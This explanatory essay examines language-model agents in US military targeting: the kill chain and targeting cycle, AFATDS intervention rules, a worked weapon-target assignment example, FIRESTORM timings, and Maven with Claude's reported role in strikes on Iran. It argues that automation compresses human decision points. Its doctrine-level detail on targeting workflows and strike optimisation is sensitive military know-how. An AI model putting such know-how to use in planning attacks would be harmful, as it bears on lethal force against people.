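# Language-Model Agents in Military Targeting and the Human Decision Point

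## How a target reaches approval, and what a language-model agent is

Military targeting means choosing what to attack or otherwise act against, and matching each target to a weapon or other means. In the United States armed forces, large staffs share this work. Different people direct sensors, read images, compile files on enemy sites, calculate weapon effects, estimate harm to civilians and give legal advice, and then a commander approves or refuses the strike. In targeting, analysts first used language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer their questions. Developers are now connecting the same models to databases, sensors and planning software, so that one instruction can start a series of steps that staff officers used to carry out separately. A model connected in this way is a language-model agent.

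In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, as head of US Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can reduce work that takes hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, placed his post at the start of a 2026 report on military decision software. Cooper's two statements can both be true, but a final approval depends on choices that other people, or now software, made earlier, which raises the question of how much remains to be decided at the end.

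### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In US practice it has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the armed forces' shared doctrine on targeting, lists what goes into each step and what must come out of it. (Later editions may differ in detail. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), an index, web access to current joint publications requires a military access card.)

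A truck-mounted missile launcher, for example, might leave its depot at night. In the find step, a sensor detects something that may matter, such as a large vehicle on a road where intelligence staff expected launchers to move. Staff can then pursue the detection at once, hand it to the slower planning process, keep looking, or discard it. If it turns out to be a protected object, they can add it to the no-strike list, which covers places such as schools and hospitals.

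To fix the launcher, staff point more sensors at it until they have a positive identification and a location accurate enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed, which determines how quickly the later steps must happen. Tracking means keeping it in view as it moves. If the sensors lose it, the staff go back to fixing and possibly to finding.

The fourth step, confusingly named "target", includes the approval. Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when forces may fire). They choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, make sure no friendly forces are in the way, and present options to someone with the authority to approve the strike. This step can be the slowest in the chain because it has so many requirements, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60,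 Targeting*. The fifth step, "engage", covers sending the order, making sure the crew receive and understand it, and carrying out the strike. The sixth, "assess", begins with a first look at the damage and may end in a recommendation to strike again.

The steps can overlap or nearly merge. An armed drone can find and fix a target with its own sensors and then attack it. For such cases, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

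### The targeting cycle around it

The kill chain is part of a wider staff process called the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases that may overlap. Most of that process happens before anyone is watching a particular target, such as a launcher on a road.

In phase 1, the commander issues objectives and guidance on which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve what. In phase 2, target development, analysts break an enemy system such as a missile force into individual entries, each covering a depot, radar or command post. They open an electronic folder for each entry and add intelligence until it meets a set standard. If an entry has a high risk of error, the commander can ask US intelligence agencies to vet it by checking that the analysts have correctly described what the place is and does. A validation board then checks each entry against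 the commander's guidance and the law of war. Entries that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The air, land, sea and special operations commands nominate targets from these lists, and staff merge the nominations into one ranked list for the coming period.

Phase 3 involves matching targets to weapons and estimating the effects, including harm to civilians. In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, and orders go out to units. Phase 5 is mission planning and execution, when the kill chain is carried out. Phase 6 is the fuller assessment, and its findings are used in the next round.

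How fast a target moves through this process depends mainly on when the staff learn of it. Planned targets are known early enough to schedule. The U.S. Air Force plans them 72 to 96 hours ahead and usually has five daily air tasking orders, the schedules that assign aircraft to missions, in progress at once. CSET thinks AI tools could shorten this decades-old timetable. Targets found too late to schedule go through dynamic targeting, where the whole sequence may have to finish in minutes.

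A time-sensitive target is one the joint force commander has marked for immediate response, because it threatens friendly forces or civilians or because the chance to hit it is valuable and brief. The launcher is a typical case, since the staff know it exists but not where it is. Such targets mostly still go through the targeting cycle. Only the joint force commander can designate them, staff must plan for them ahead of time, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say the key to success is "performing as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". Before the launcher leaves its depot, somebody should have decided how much risk to civilians is acceptable and who may give permission to fire.

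When a crew strikes a planned target, even more of the decisions have already been made. The late steps of the chain "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", in the Joint Chiefs' words, although a check can still lead to a change or a cancellation.

### Who can stop a target

Several specialists handle a target before the commander does, and each can hold it up in a different way.

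| Who | Usual work | What this person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collection manager | Ranks requests for intelligence and assigns sensors to them | A search. A request that ranks too low gets no sensor |
| Imagery analyst | Identifies objects in pictures and video | An identification. "I can't tell what that is" keeps a target from being fixed |
| Target developer | Builds the folder and proposes aimpoints | A nomination. An entry below the required standard stays off the candidate list |
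| Weapons specialist | Matches weapons to targets and estimates their effects | A pairing. The specialist can report that no option is feasible, or that expected civilian harm calls for a higher approver |
| Lawyer | Advises on the law of war and rules of engagement | Nothing by formal veto. An objection works by persuading the commander |
| Commander | Sets guidance and approves the ranked list | Any target on the list, and any attack under the commander's authority |

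These divisions are less clear in practice. Sorrell, a US Army targeting officer, describes Army target production teams in the *Field Artillery Professional Bulletin* in which two junior imagery analysts are also certified to estimate collateral damage. Checks continue after the commander's approval. Flying units verify the coordinates and elevations they receive, and for planned missions the US Air Force normally delegates authority to engage to the weapon's operator.

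Formally, most of the people in the table can only withhold their own product or advise against using someone else's. This is true even of the national intelligence agencies. Their vetting responses inform the commander about risk and uncertainty but, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, do not restrict the authority to engage. In practice, small refusals probably matter a good deal. An analyst who cannot identify a vehicle may end the process before an approval file exists. If software takes over the analyst's part, that refusal disappears unless someone builds an equivalent into the software.

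Approvers were removed from the evidence before any of this software existed. Major General Margaret Woodward, who commanded US air forces in Africa during the 2011 Libya campaign, told a conference that year that a single support organisation, the Air Force Targeting Center, had developed about 75 percent of her targets and 90 percent of the weapon solutions. Her decisions relied on work done elsewhere by people who could explain it over the phone.

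### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot search a database or move a drone. An agent consists of a model, a set of software tools, and a controlling program that passes text between them. The controlling program runs a loop:

1. A person gives a goal, such as "find the launcher that left the depot last night".
2. The model writes a plan: check recent vehicle detections, compare them with radar tracks, look for radio activity.
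3. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and its inputs. Here it might be a search for large vehicles within 40 kilometres of the depot since midnight.
4. The controlling program runs the search and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
5. The model produces the next step in light of that result. It may call another tool, revise the plan, or stop and report.

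Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, two fellows at Harvard, make much the same distinction in the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* (2024). They describe an agent as working through a series of tasks toward an assigned objective, while an ordinary language model depends on individual prompts. They want the Pentagon to try agents for ranking targets on the joint list and for writing the orders that follow from a plan. Their article argues for using agents and reports no trial, but it shows that supporters expect agents to be used well before final approval in the targeting cycle.

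Each result in the loop shapes the next call, so a mistake in an early search can affect every later step. The agent also makes many small choices that nobody individually requested, such as which database to search, how far back to look, and which of two conflicting reports to keep.

What an agent can do depends on the permissions attached to its tools. A tool with read access can only retrieve information from a system, while one with write access can create or change something there, such as a record, message or order. An engineer can limit write access, for example by letting an agent prepare a drone tasking but requiring a person to release it.

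An invented request illustrates the difference. An analyst types, "Where is the launcher from the northern depot?"

A chat assistant answers a question from the reports it holds, for example that a patrol saw the vehicle at a road junction at 21:40. The analyst then decides whether to believe the answer and what to do next.

An agent with read access searches the imagery detections, radar tracks and intercepted radio reports. It finds two candidate locations, a quarry and a farm, drops the farm because the report behind it is older, and returns the quarry with a short justification. The agent has changed nothing outside the conversation except the analyst's understanding of the battlefield, which may not include the farm at all.

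An agent with write access then drafts a tasking to send a drone to the quarry. If an officer releases the tasking, the drone watches the quarry instead of the farm. The agent also opens an approval file with coordinates, an image, a proposed weapon and a collateral damage estimate, and the file joins a queue. A question about a location has now become a proposal to strike one, and the work has moved from the find step into the target step without the separate handovers at which a collection manager or a weapons specialist might have objected.

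Both kinds of function already exist in some form. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, takes plain-language queries and has agents that recommend next steps.

### What makes a step a decision point

A decision point is a step at which a person could still change what happens. That takes three things. The person needs authority: the standing to refuse, alter or delay the action, and to have others obey. The person needs information, enough to notice a reason for refusing if one exists. And the person needs time to take that information in and act on it before the moment passes. (How much human control the law demands is a separate question.)

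US doctrine contains parts of this idea. The U.S. Air Force wants the command post with the "best information or situational awareness" to have the authority to engage, which in effect keeps the first two conditions together. In phase 4 of the targeting cycle, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require planners to brief the commander on both the target selections and the reasoning behind them. The briefing passes analysts' information to the one person who can act on it for the whole force.

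An officer's signature on a target file proves only that the officer had the authority to approve it. Suppose the quarry file reaches an officer at 03:10. It contains a clear image of a launcher, a proposed weapon and a low estimate of civilian harm, but it omits the farm and does not show that the image is six hours old. If forty such files arrive in an hour, the officer has ninety seconds for each. The signature would be valid even though the officer had neither the information nor the time to find the flaw. The step would become a decision point if the officer had the search log, ten minutes per file and the power to order another drone pass.

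A fair objection to this standard is that commanders have never inspected all the raw evidence, and an army could hardly function if they tried. They trust their staffs, so perhaps they should also trust software that performs as well. Part of the answer is that staff members had their own chances to reject the target, and the commander could question them. An agent can leave a fuller record of its steps than a tired analyst would, but this helps only if somebody has time to read it. Time was already short before such software was used, since dynamic targeting had to finish in minutes.

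With ninety seconds per file, the last person able to change the outcome at the quarry may have been the officer who released the drone tasking, or an engineer who, months earlier, set the age at which the software drops a report.

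## Artillery fire-direction software before language models

By 2002, US artillery staffs already had a setting that made software drop old reports, in a program called the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). The program takes in requests for fire, compares them with rules that the commander's staff have entered, ranks them, picks a weapon and ammunition, and sends the order. Developers began work on it in the early 1980s, and the Army's 1st Cavalry Division received it in 1996, according to *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. In the article, a manager at Raytheon, the manufacturer, described it as a "rules-based expert system", meaning that people write if-then rules and the computer applies them. Computers were routing requests to the right unit and pairing targets with weapons, two jobs that developers now want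 agents to do, more than twenty years before anyone could try a language model on either.

### One fire mission

Suppose an observer with an infantry company spots enemy mortars behind a wood. The U.S. Army field manual *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Battalion* (2001) describes what happens next.

The observer sends a digital message with the target's location and type. The company's fire support team, artillery soldiers who work alongside the infantry, removes duplicate reports and forwards the request to the battalion and brigade staffs that coordinate fire. AFATDS then checks how much the commander values this kind of target, whether the target lies in the unit's own area, and whether anyone has drawn a restriction on the map there.

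A request can also come from a radar that locates enemy guns. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2002) explains how AFATDS handles these requests. If a radar's call for fire does not meet the stored guidance, the software denies the mission but keeps the location on a list of suspect targets. It compares that entry with new suspects until the entry passes an age limit, the "target decay time". A match between two reports can produce a fire mission that neither would have produced alone. A radar may also send an intelligence report without requesting fire. AFATDS can turn that report into a fire mission if the target type is on the commander's list of high-payoff targets and the report meets set standards of accuracy and reliability. The agent in the launcher example similarly went from information to a proposed strike, but AFATDS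 did so by following a written rule.

Once a target passes the screen, AFATDS can select cannon, mortars, attack helicopters, naval guns or aircraft to attack it, then recommend a firing unit, a type of shell and a number of volleys. It uses unit locations, ammunition counts, weather data and the military's tables of weapon effects. The commander's staff can exclude a unit or reserve a type of ammunition. If the battalion's guns cannot deliver the required volume of fire, AFATDS prepares a request to a higher headquarters for additional fire.

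Someone also has to clear the fire, which means making sure it will not hit friendly troops or cross the path of aircraft. According to the U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Fire Support for the Combined Arms Commander* (2002), the infantry or armoured commander who controls the ground is responsible for this, and a fire support officer normally runs the check as a drill in the command post.

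In *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, Hughes (1995), a US Army major, described how a shot that would cross an air corridor is cleared. An intelligence source reports an enemy missile, and AFATDS at corps headquarters finds it on the high-payoff list and pairs it with a weapon. Because the shot would cross the corridor, an amber warning appears in the operator's "intervention window". The operator clicks "OK", which sends a message to the Army's liaison team at the air operations centre. A second operator there presses a handshake icon and approves or denies the request. Approved missions go to the firing unit. Hughes added that in the "optimum system" nobody at the corps cell would have to intervene, and that the designers had planned AFATDS to work this way.

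The last calculation is technical fire direction. A computer in the battery or on the gun uses the locations of the gun and the target, the weather, the temperature of the propellant and the weight of the shell to calculate the settings that the gun crew use to fire.

### Which missions stop for a person

A fire mission may pass through several command posts between the observer and the gun. At each post, AFATDS can hold the mission for a person to review or let it through, depending on intervention rules that the staff write in advance. The rules can differ between posts and between phases of a battle.

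In the strictest arrangement in the 2001 manual, most missions stop at every post, or at least at the brigade's fire support cell and the battalion's fire direction centre. Only critical missions that the staff named beforehand pass through automatically. The U.S. Army suggested this arrangement when ammunition is low, few guns are available, or the rules of engagement are restrictive. For speed, the staff can let most missions pass without stopping. They can also set up a "quickfire channel", which connects an observer or a radar to a firing unit and skips some or all of the posts between. The bypassed posts receive a message that the mission is happening.

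Loose intervention rules were meant for situations such as a battery assigned to an advancing battalion that might drive into an ambush. The guns had to respond at once, so the rules were to allow the greatest possible speed while still protecting friendly troops. The manual required very permissive rules of engagement for this arrangement and prohibited making it normal practice.

In its manual's chapter on command systems, the Army noted that commanders could specify missions to stop for review, but that "human intervention is not usually recommended", because the designers had built AFATDS to plan and execute automatically. Two chapters later, however, it told battalions to keep control of their guns as centralized as feasible, since there would probably be more calls for fire than guns to answer them. The two passages are compatible if central control means control through stored criteria,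 and the manual suggests that good criteria let the computer take over much of the sorting. An officer could then control a battalion tightly while personally reviewing few of its missions.

When the software finishes its analysis, the fire direction officer approves the result "either through intervention or pre-established standards", as the U.S. Army puts it. Under pre-established standards, the officer approves a class of missions, perhaps hours before any of them exists. The decision point is then when the staff set the standards, by the test of authority, information and time. They may have had plenty of time, but they could not know anything about the particular mortars behind the wood.

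A stop does not guarantee an adequate check either. In Hughes's example, the amber warning concerned an air corridor, so the corps operator had a reason to ask about aircraft but no new reason to ask whether the missile was really there.

Some checks depended on people rather than software. Artillery crews call a mission "danger close" when friendly troops are within 600 metres of where cannon shells should land. A trained observer normally includes this warning in the request, but an untrained one under fire may forget. In 2001 AFATDS did not raise the alert automatically, and the Army expected someone in a fire support cell or fire direction centre to notice. In static situations, staff could sometimes draw a restricted area on the digital map as a substitute. If they had not drawn one and the intervention rules let the mission through without stopping it for review, the person expected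 to notice the danger would not have seen the mission.

Stored guidance also goes out of date. If ammunition fails to arrive or a new enemy unit appears, criteria set that morning can become "dangerously wrong", as the U.S. Army put it. Its manual notes that updating the guidance is just as important when soldiers do the work by hand, but much harder to overlook. An officer who applies the guidance to every mission has repeated chances to see that it no longer fits, whereas software keeps applying the last version entered.

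### The arithmetic of assigning weapons

Operations researchers have a standard form for the choice AFATDS makes when several weapons face several targets, the weapon-target assignment problem. It asks for the assignment that minimises

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys target j. The term xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i is assigned to target j and 0 otherwise, and each weapon can be assigned to only one target. For each target, multiplying the chances that each assigned weapon fails gives the chance that the target survives, assuming the weapons succeed or fail independently. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding the results for all targets gives the expected total value of the targets that survive.

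Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. Weapon 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 against A and 0.8 against B. Weapon 2 succeeds with probability 0.7 against A and 0.1 against B.

The obvious method of sending the best weapon to the most valuable target can destroy less total value than another assignment. If weapon 1 fires at A, it destroys an expected 9 points of value. Weapon 2 can then add 0.7 by also firing at A, where only 1 point is still expected to survive, or 0.6 by firing at B, so the best total is 9.7. Sending weapon 1 to B and weapon 2 to A gives 4.8 + 7 = 11.8. Weapon 1 is better against both targets, but it is more useful against B because weapon 2 is nearly useless there.

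Now suppose the staff raise A's value to 18 and change nothing else.

| Assignment | Expected value destroyed if A is worth 10 | Expected value destroyed if A is worth 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 to A, weapon 2 to B | 9.6 | 16.8 |
| Both to A | 9.7 | 17.46 |
| Weapon 1 to B, weapon 2 to A | 11.8 | 17.4 |
| Both to B | 4.92 | 4.92 |

Both weapons now go to A and none to B. The margin is only 17.46 to 17.4, and the switch happens when A's value passes about 17.8. If a staff officer had entered 17, the plan would have sent a weapon against B, with an 80 percent chance of destroying it. Nobody can measure whether an enemy radar is worth 17 or 18. The number is a judgement about what matters in the coming battle, and the rest is arithmetic. An officer who reviews only the result will see a correct solution to the problem as entered.

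The formula also has no term for civilians. Someone has to make another judgement beforehand about how to account for them, either by forbidding certain assignments or by lowering the value of attacking a target near people's homes.

The comparison holds even if AFATDS does not solve this exact equation. The Army's manuals describe a program that ranks missions by value and applies stored criteria to them. The values come from the same kind of source. The commander approves the list of high-payoff targets and the guidance on how to attack them, and the staff translate both into settings.

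### FIRESTORM and the 20-second claim

In 2020 the Army tested FIRESTORM, a newer program for the same job, at Project Convergence in the Arizona desert. This was the first of a planned annual series of demonstrations. FIRESTORM combined video, terrain, weather and target coordinates to find the best weapon for each target, according to Fox News' *New Army accelerated multi-node attack enabled by AI at Project Convergence 2020*. It then tasked the chosen units, as the U.S. Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise* describes. Most of this would have been familiar to an AFATDS operator. The Army's main claim was that the new arrangement worked faster across a wider network, which included satellites.

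The published times measure different intervals. Before the exercise, General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, gave "less than 20 seconds" as the time from a satellite or drone detecting a target to artillery opening fire, as Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reported. Army officials at the event claimed a cut from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but they measured only to the order to engage, before any gun fired. They also said the time depended on network quality and the number of relays, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). A U.S. Army article on FIRESTORM gave 32 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes for older technology to get data back to a soldier.

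A reporter for the defence publisher Janes watched the demonstration and judged that the Army had "seemingly achieved" the 20-second goal. The reporter also described a series of misfires, after which people at the site began asking whether the network was a single point of failure. The evidence supports a large reduction in time under test conditions, where the Army chose the range, the targets and when to start the clock, but it is weaker evidence about a battle in which an enemy is jamming the radios.

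Some of the nineteen minutes saved had presumably been spent on retyping and waiting, which nobody would want back. But The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War* attributed part of the gain to coordinates no longer passing through lengthy procedures at higher headquarters before reaching a weapon. The quickfire channels of 2001 also saved time by removing posts at which someone might have objected. The article reported that the pairing still needed approval, but if the whole sequence lasts 20 seconds, the approver has only a fraction of that, far less than the ninety seconds per file that was too short in the quarry example.

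A commander can sensibly decide in advance to fire back at once when enemy guns are shelling friendly troops and a radar has located the guns, because more troops die with each minute of review. The argument for skipping review is much weaker when an analyst has to identify the target from an ambiguous picture, because the extra minutes might change the identification.

### What written rules make possible

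The limits of a program like AFATDS make it easier to check. A digital fire request has set fields, such as a location and a target type. The program cannot take into account a patrol's remark that the vehicle "looked more like a tractor" unless a soldier translates it into an entry in one of those fields.

The same request, processed with the same database, should also give the same answer. Staff can therefore replay a mission, change one value and see the effect, as with the change from 10 to 18 above. This works only if they know which database was in use. The Army told battalions to name, number and date their databases so that every post could identify the one in use, and to specify who could change them. If AFATDS rejects a mission, an officer can look for the rule that caused the rejection and correct it if it is wrong.

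None of this protects against bad data, because the software would process a false entry the same way as a true one. During rehearsals, battalions entered practice data into AFATDS, and outside posts on the network could not tell it from real data unless someone had warned them.

Language models have nearly the opposite strengths. They accept almost any text, including the remark about the tractor, which is a large part of their appeal to a staff overloaded with reports. But rephrasing a question can change the answer. With common settings, even the same wording can produce different answers, because the program picks each word partly at random. Engineers can reduce that randomness, but the model remains sensitive to wording. There is also no list of rules to inspect afterwards, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. If an officer asks the model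 for its reasons, the explanation it generates may not match what led to the answer.

An engineer can combine a language model with rule-based software by having the model fill in the fields from reports and the software pair targets with weapons. The pairing would remain repeatable and open to inspection. But it would depend on the target type entered by the model, the least predictable part of the system, because that type determines the value the commander's guidance assigns to the target.

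## The Maven Smart System and its chat assistant

The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon buys from the data company Palantir, puts a language model on the same screen as software that detects possible targets and suggests ways to strike them. It grew out of a much narrower tool from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch, and according to CSIS, some of the footage was never reviewed. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery.

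Project Maven used computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in pictures, to examine images before people did. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. Palantir's platform combined the models' detections with radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using the platform to draw on 179 data sources.

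Maven has also expanded to cover every step of the kill chain from detection to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this process used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as space. In March 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. That September, a senior official said Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Not all of them plan strikes, as the Pentagon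 also uses Maven for logistics, force readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

### A strike in the public demonstrations

The Pentagon has demonstrated the workflow in public. Pieced together from CSIS's description, it runs as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Labels an object in live drone or satellite imagery and draws a yellow box around it | Looks at the box and can confirm or correct the label |
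| Nominate | Carries the detection over to strike planning | Selects the detection as a target |
| Pair | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could strike, with time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares the options and picks one |
| Order | Sends the order from the same screen | Orders the strike |
| Assess | Shows sensor feeds of the target | Watches the effects |

The first four human actions come before the weapon is on its way, and the user could stop at any of them, but some steps let the user notice more than others. At the detection step, the user can look at a picture and may see that the "launcher" is a crane. At the pairing step, the user sees only the options the software proposed and the numbers it attached to them.

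CSIS's description of the demonstration includes no lawyer, validation board or collateral damage estimate. Real commands still employ people for this work, so their absence from a short demonstration is weak evidence about real strikes. But the demonstration shows that one user can take a target from yellow box to strike order. Previously, an imagery analyst and a weapons specialist would each have handled the target in a separate system, and either could have objected. A command that wants to keep those chances to object has to recreate them through permissions, for example by barring the person who confirms a detection from ordering the strike.

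### What the language models added

Maven's chat assistant came later. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Claude worked through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the data in Maven.

An analyst could type a question to the chat assistant in plain language. Sean Batir told Katrina Manson for her book *Project Maven* that a language model can also take in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models and identify patterns across time. Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said the model could also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action.

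Answers of this kind are harder to check than a yellow box. If the assistant reports that fuel trucks have begun visiting a warehouse every third night, that conclusion may rest on four hundred detections over two months, some of them wrong. An analyst would have to go back through the images to find the errors, but the Pentagon bought the software because analysts did not have time to look at all the images.

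Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists several tools built on language models. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Another feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process, and includes a library of disclosure policies that a language model can search. A mistake in that feature could expose a secret or delay sharing with an ally, but it would not add a target to a target list.

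Two other tools let users make assistants of their own. Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants with an organisation's information and software tools, and Maven Logic lets people build, test and release language-model functions without writing code. This widens the group of people who can settle a targeting decision in advance. In the quarry example, an engineer had set the age at which the software dropped a report. With a no-code tool, a staff officer could build a function that sorts reports by relevance, and colleagues who used it would inherit that officer's idea of what is relevant. How far such an assistant could act on its own would depend on whether its tools had write access. (The Pentagon has a separate programme for agents, called Agent Network.)

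Palantir showed a more ambitious assistant in a 2023 video, before Claude reached the classified networks. In the video, an analyst asks about battlefield conditions, receives information and proposed courses of action, and then uses the same interface to set parts of the plan in motion. Palantir invented the scenario to illustrate functions it planned to build. In March 2026 it published examples closer to a finished product, in which Maven receives detections from drone sensors or an outside AI system, and an agent answers questions about them or recommends next steps.

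Evidence from actual operations covers much less. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Stanley confirmed US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations against Iran. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon used Claude inside Maven to analyse intelligence data. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Stanley also said that Maven generated courses of action for strike units, including munitions and directions of attack. But he was describing Maven as a whole, and an ordinary planning algorithm, rather than a language model, could have produced those courses of action. None of these accounts describes a real operation in which someone went from a typed question to a plan being carried out, as in the 2023 video.

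### How much faster, and with how many people

The best-known figure comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. CSIS quotes the assessment, and CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison.

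Such savings might come from spending less time gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before this software, staff spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it. If the 2003 cell had worked like that, the analysis alone would have occupied 60 people. A team of 20 would have to analyse each target in a third of the time, or leave part of the analysis to software. This is only a rough indication, because Cukor was speaking loosely and about no particular cell, but it suggests that Maven replaces some judgement as well as a lot of retyping.

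The wartime figures are larger and harder to compare. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, compare it with the opening phase of the 2003 invasion, before Maven existed, and write that the tempo more than doubled. Few writers would describe a tenfold rise as more than doubling, so the two comparisons probably measure different things. The tenfold figure may describe what a staff of a given size can process, but CSIS does not give its baseline.

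An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Kane and Chaudhry cite the same book for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would be five times the total for the opening day in Iran. Over the whole campaign, US forces struck only about 340 targets a day (roughly 13,000 in 38 days), presumably because aircraft, crews and munitions also limit the pace. If the 5,000 figure is right, Maven can prepare targets far faster than the military can strike them, and a command could use the spare capacity to check targets.

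In October 2026, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, the old method comes to 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike, and the new one to about 14 seconds per strike. Nobody can examine a target in 14 seconds, so if Sankar is right, other people or other software have settled each target's identity and surroundings before the planner arranges the strikes.

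All of these figures measure speed or staff numbers. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but neither CSIS nor the officials it quotes give an error rate from before or after Maven.

### What Claude did in the Iran war

Accounts of Claude's part in the opening strikes differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He adds that the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce new lists within minutes. He does not attribute that description to any official.

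In an article about the mistaken strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude. It reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

Some of the disagreement may come from retelling. Kane and Chaudhry's source is a Washington Post report of 4 March. Capital Brief's summary of the Post's reporting attributes the targeting and prioritisation to Maven and describes Claude as embedded in it. Maven also contains computer-vision models and a recommendation algorithm, so a statement that is true of Maven can become false when a writer replaces "Maven" with "Claude".

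The word "target" is also ambiguous. In US doctrine, a place becomes a listed target only after a board has validated its folder. If Claude picks out a compound and an analyst then opens a folder on it, the Times is right that Claude created no target, but it is also correct to say that Claude generated a candidate. Either way, the model influenced which places people examined.

MIT Technology Review's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions* (2026) gives the clearest description of ranking, which is a separate task. A defence official, speaking on condition of anonymity, said staff might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system on a classified network. They might then ask it to analyse the information and rank which targets to strike first, and people would vet the result. The official described a possible use and did not confirm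 that anyone had ranked targets this way in Iran.

A chatbot used like this adds no targets to the list, but the order it puts them in can still affect which ones are struck. Suppose a staff has 60 candidates and enough aircraft to strike 20 tonight. The chatbot ranks a missile battery 45th because the report on it used an outdated name for the missile. Officers carefully vet the top 20 and find nothing wrong with them, but this does not reveal the mistake. To find it, they would also have to read the other 40 files, which is the work they asked the chatbot to save them.

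Sankar rejected the idea of "AI picking the targets" and called targeting a process. His statement fits every account above, since a person may approve each target after software has narrowed the choice. There is fairly good evidence that Claude helped direct attention, but only weak evidence that it produced the list of 1,000 by itself.

### The contract dispute and the change of models

Claude lost its place in Maven over the terms of Anthropic's contract. The company had relaxed its conditions for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude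 Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, with Claude still in Maven. In mid-March Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing Claude, so it probably remained in Maven for all of the first 38 days of the war.

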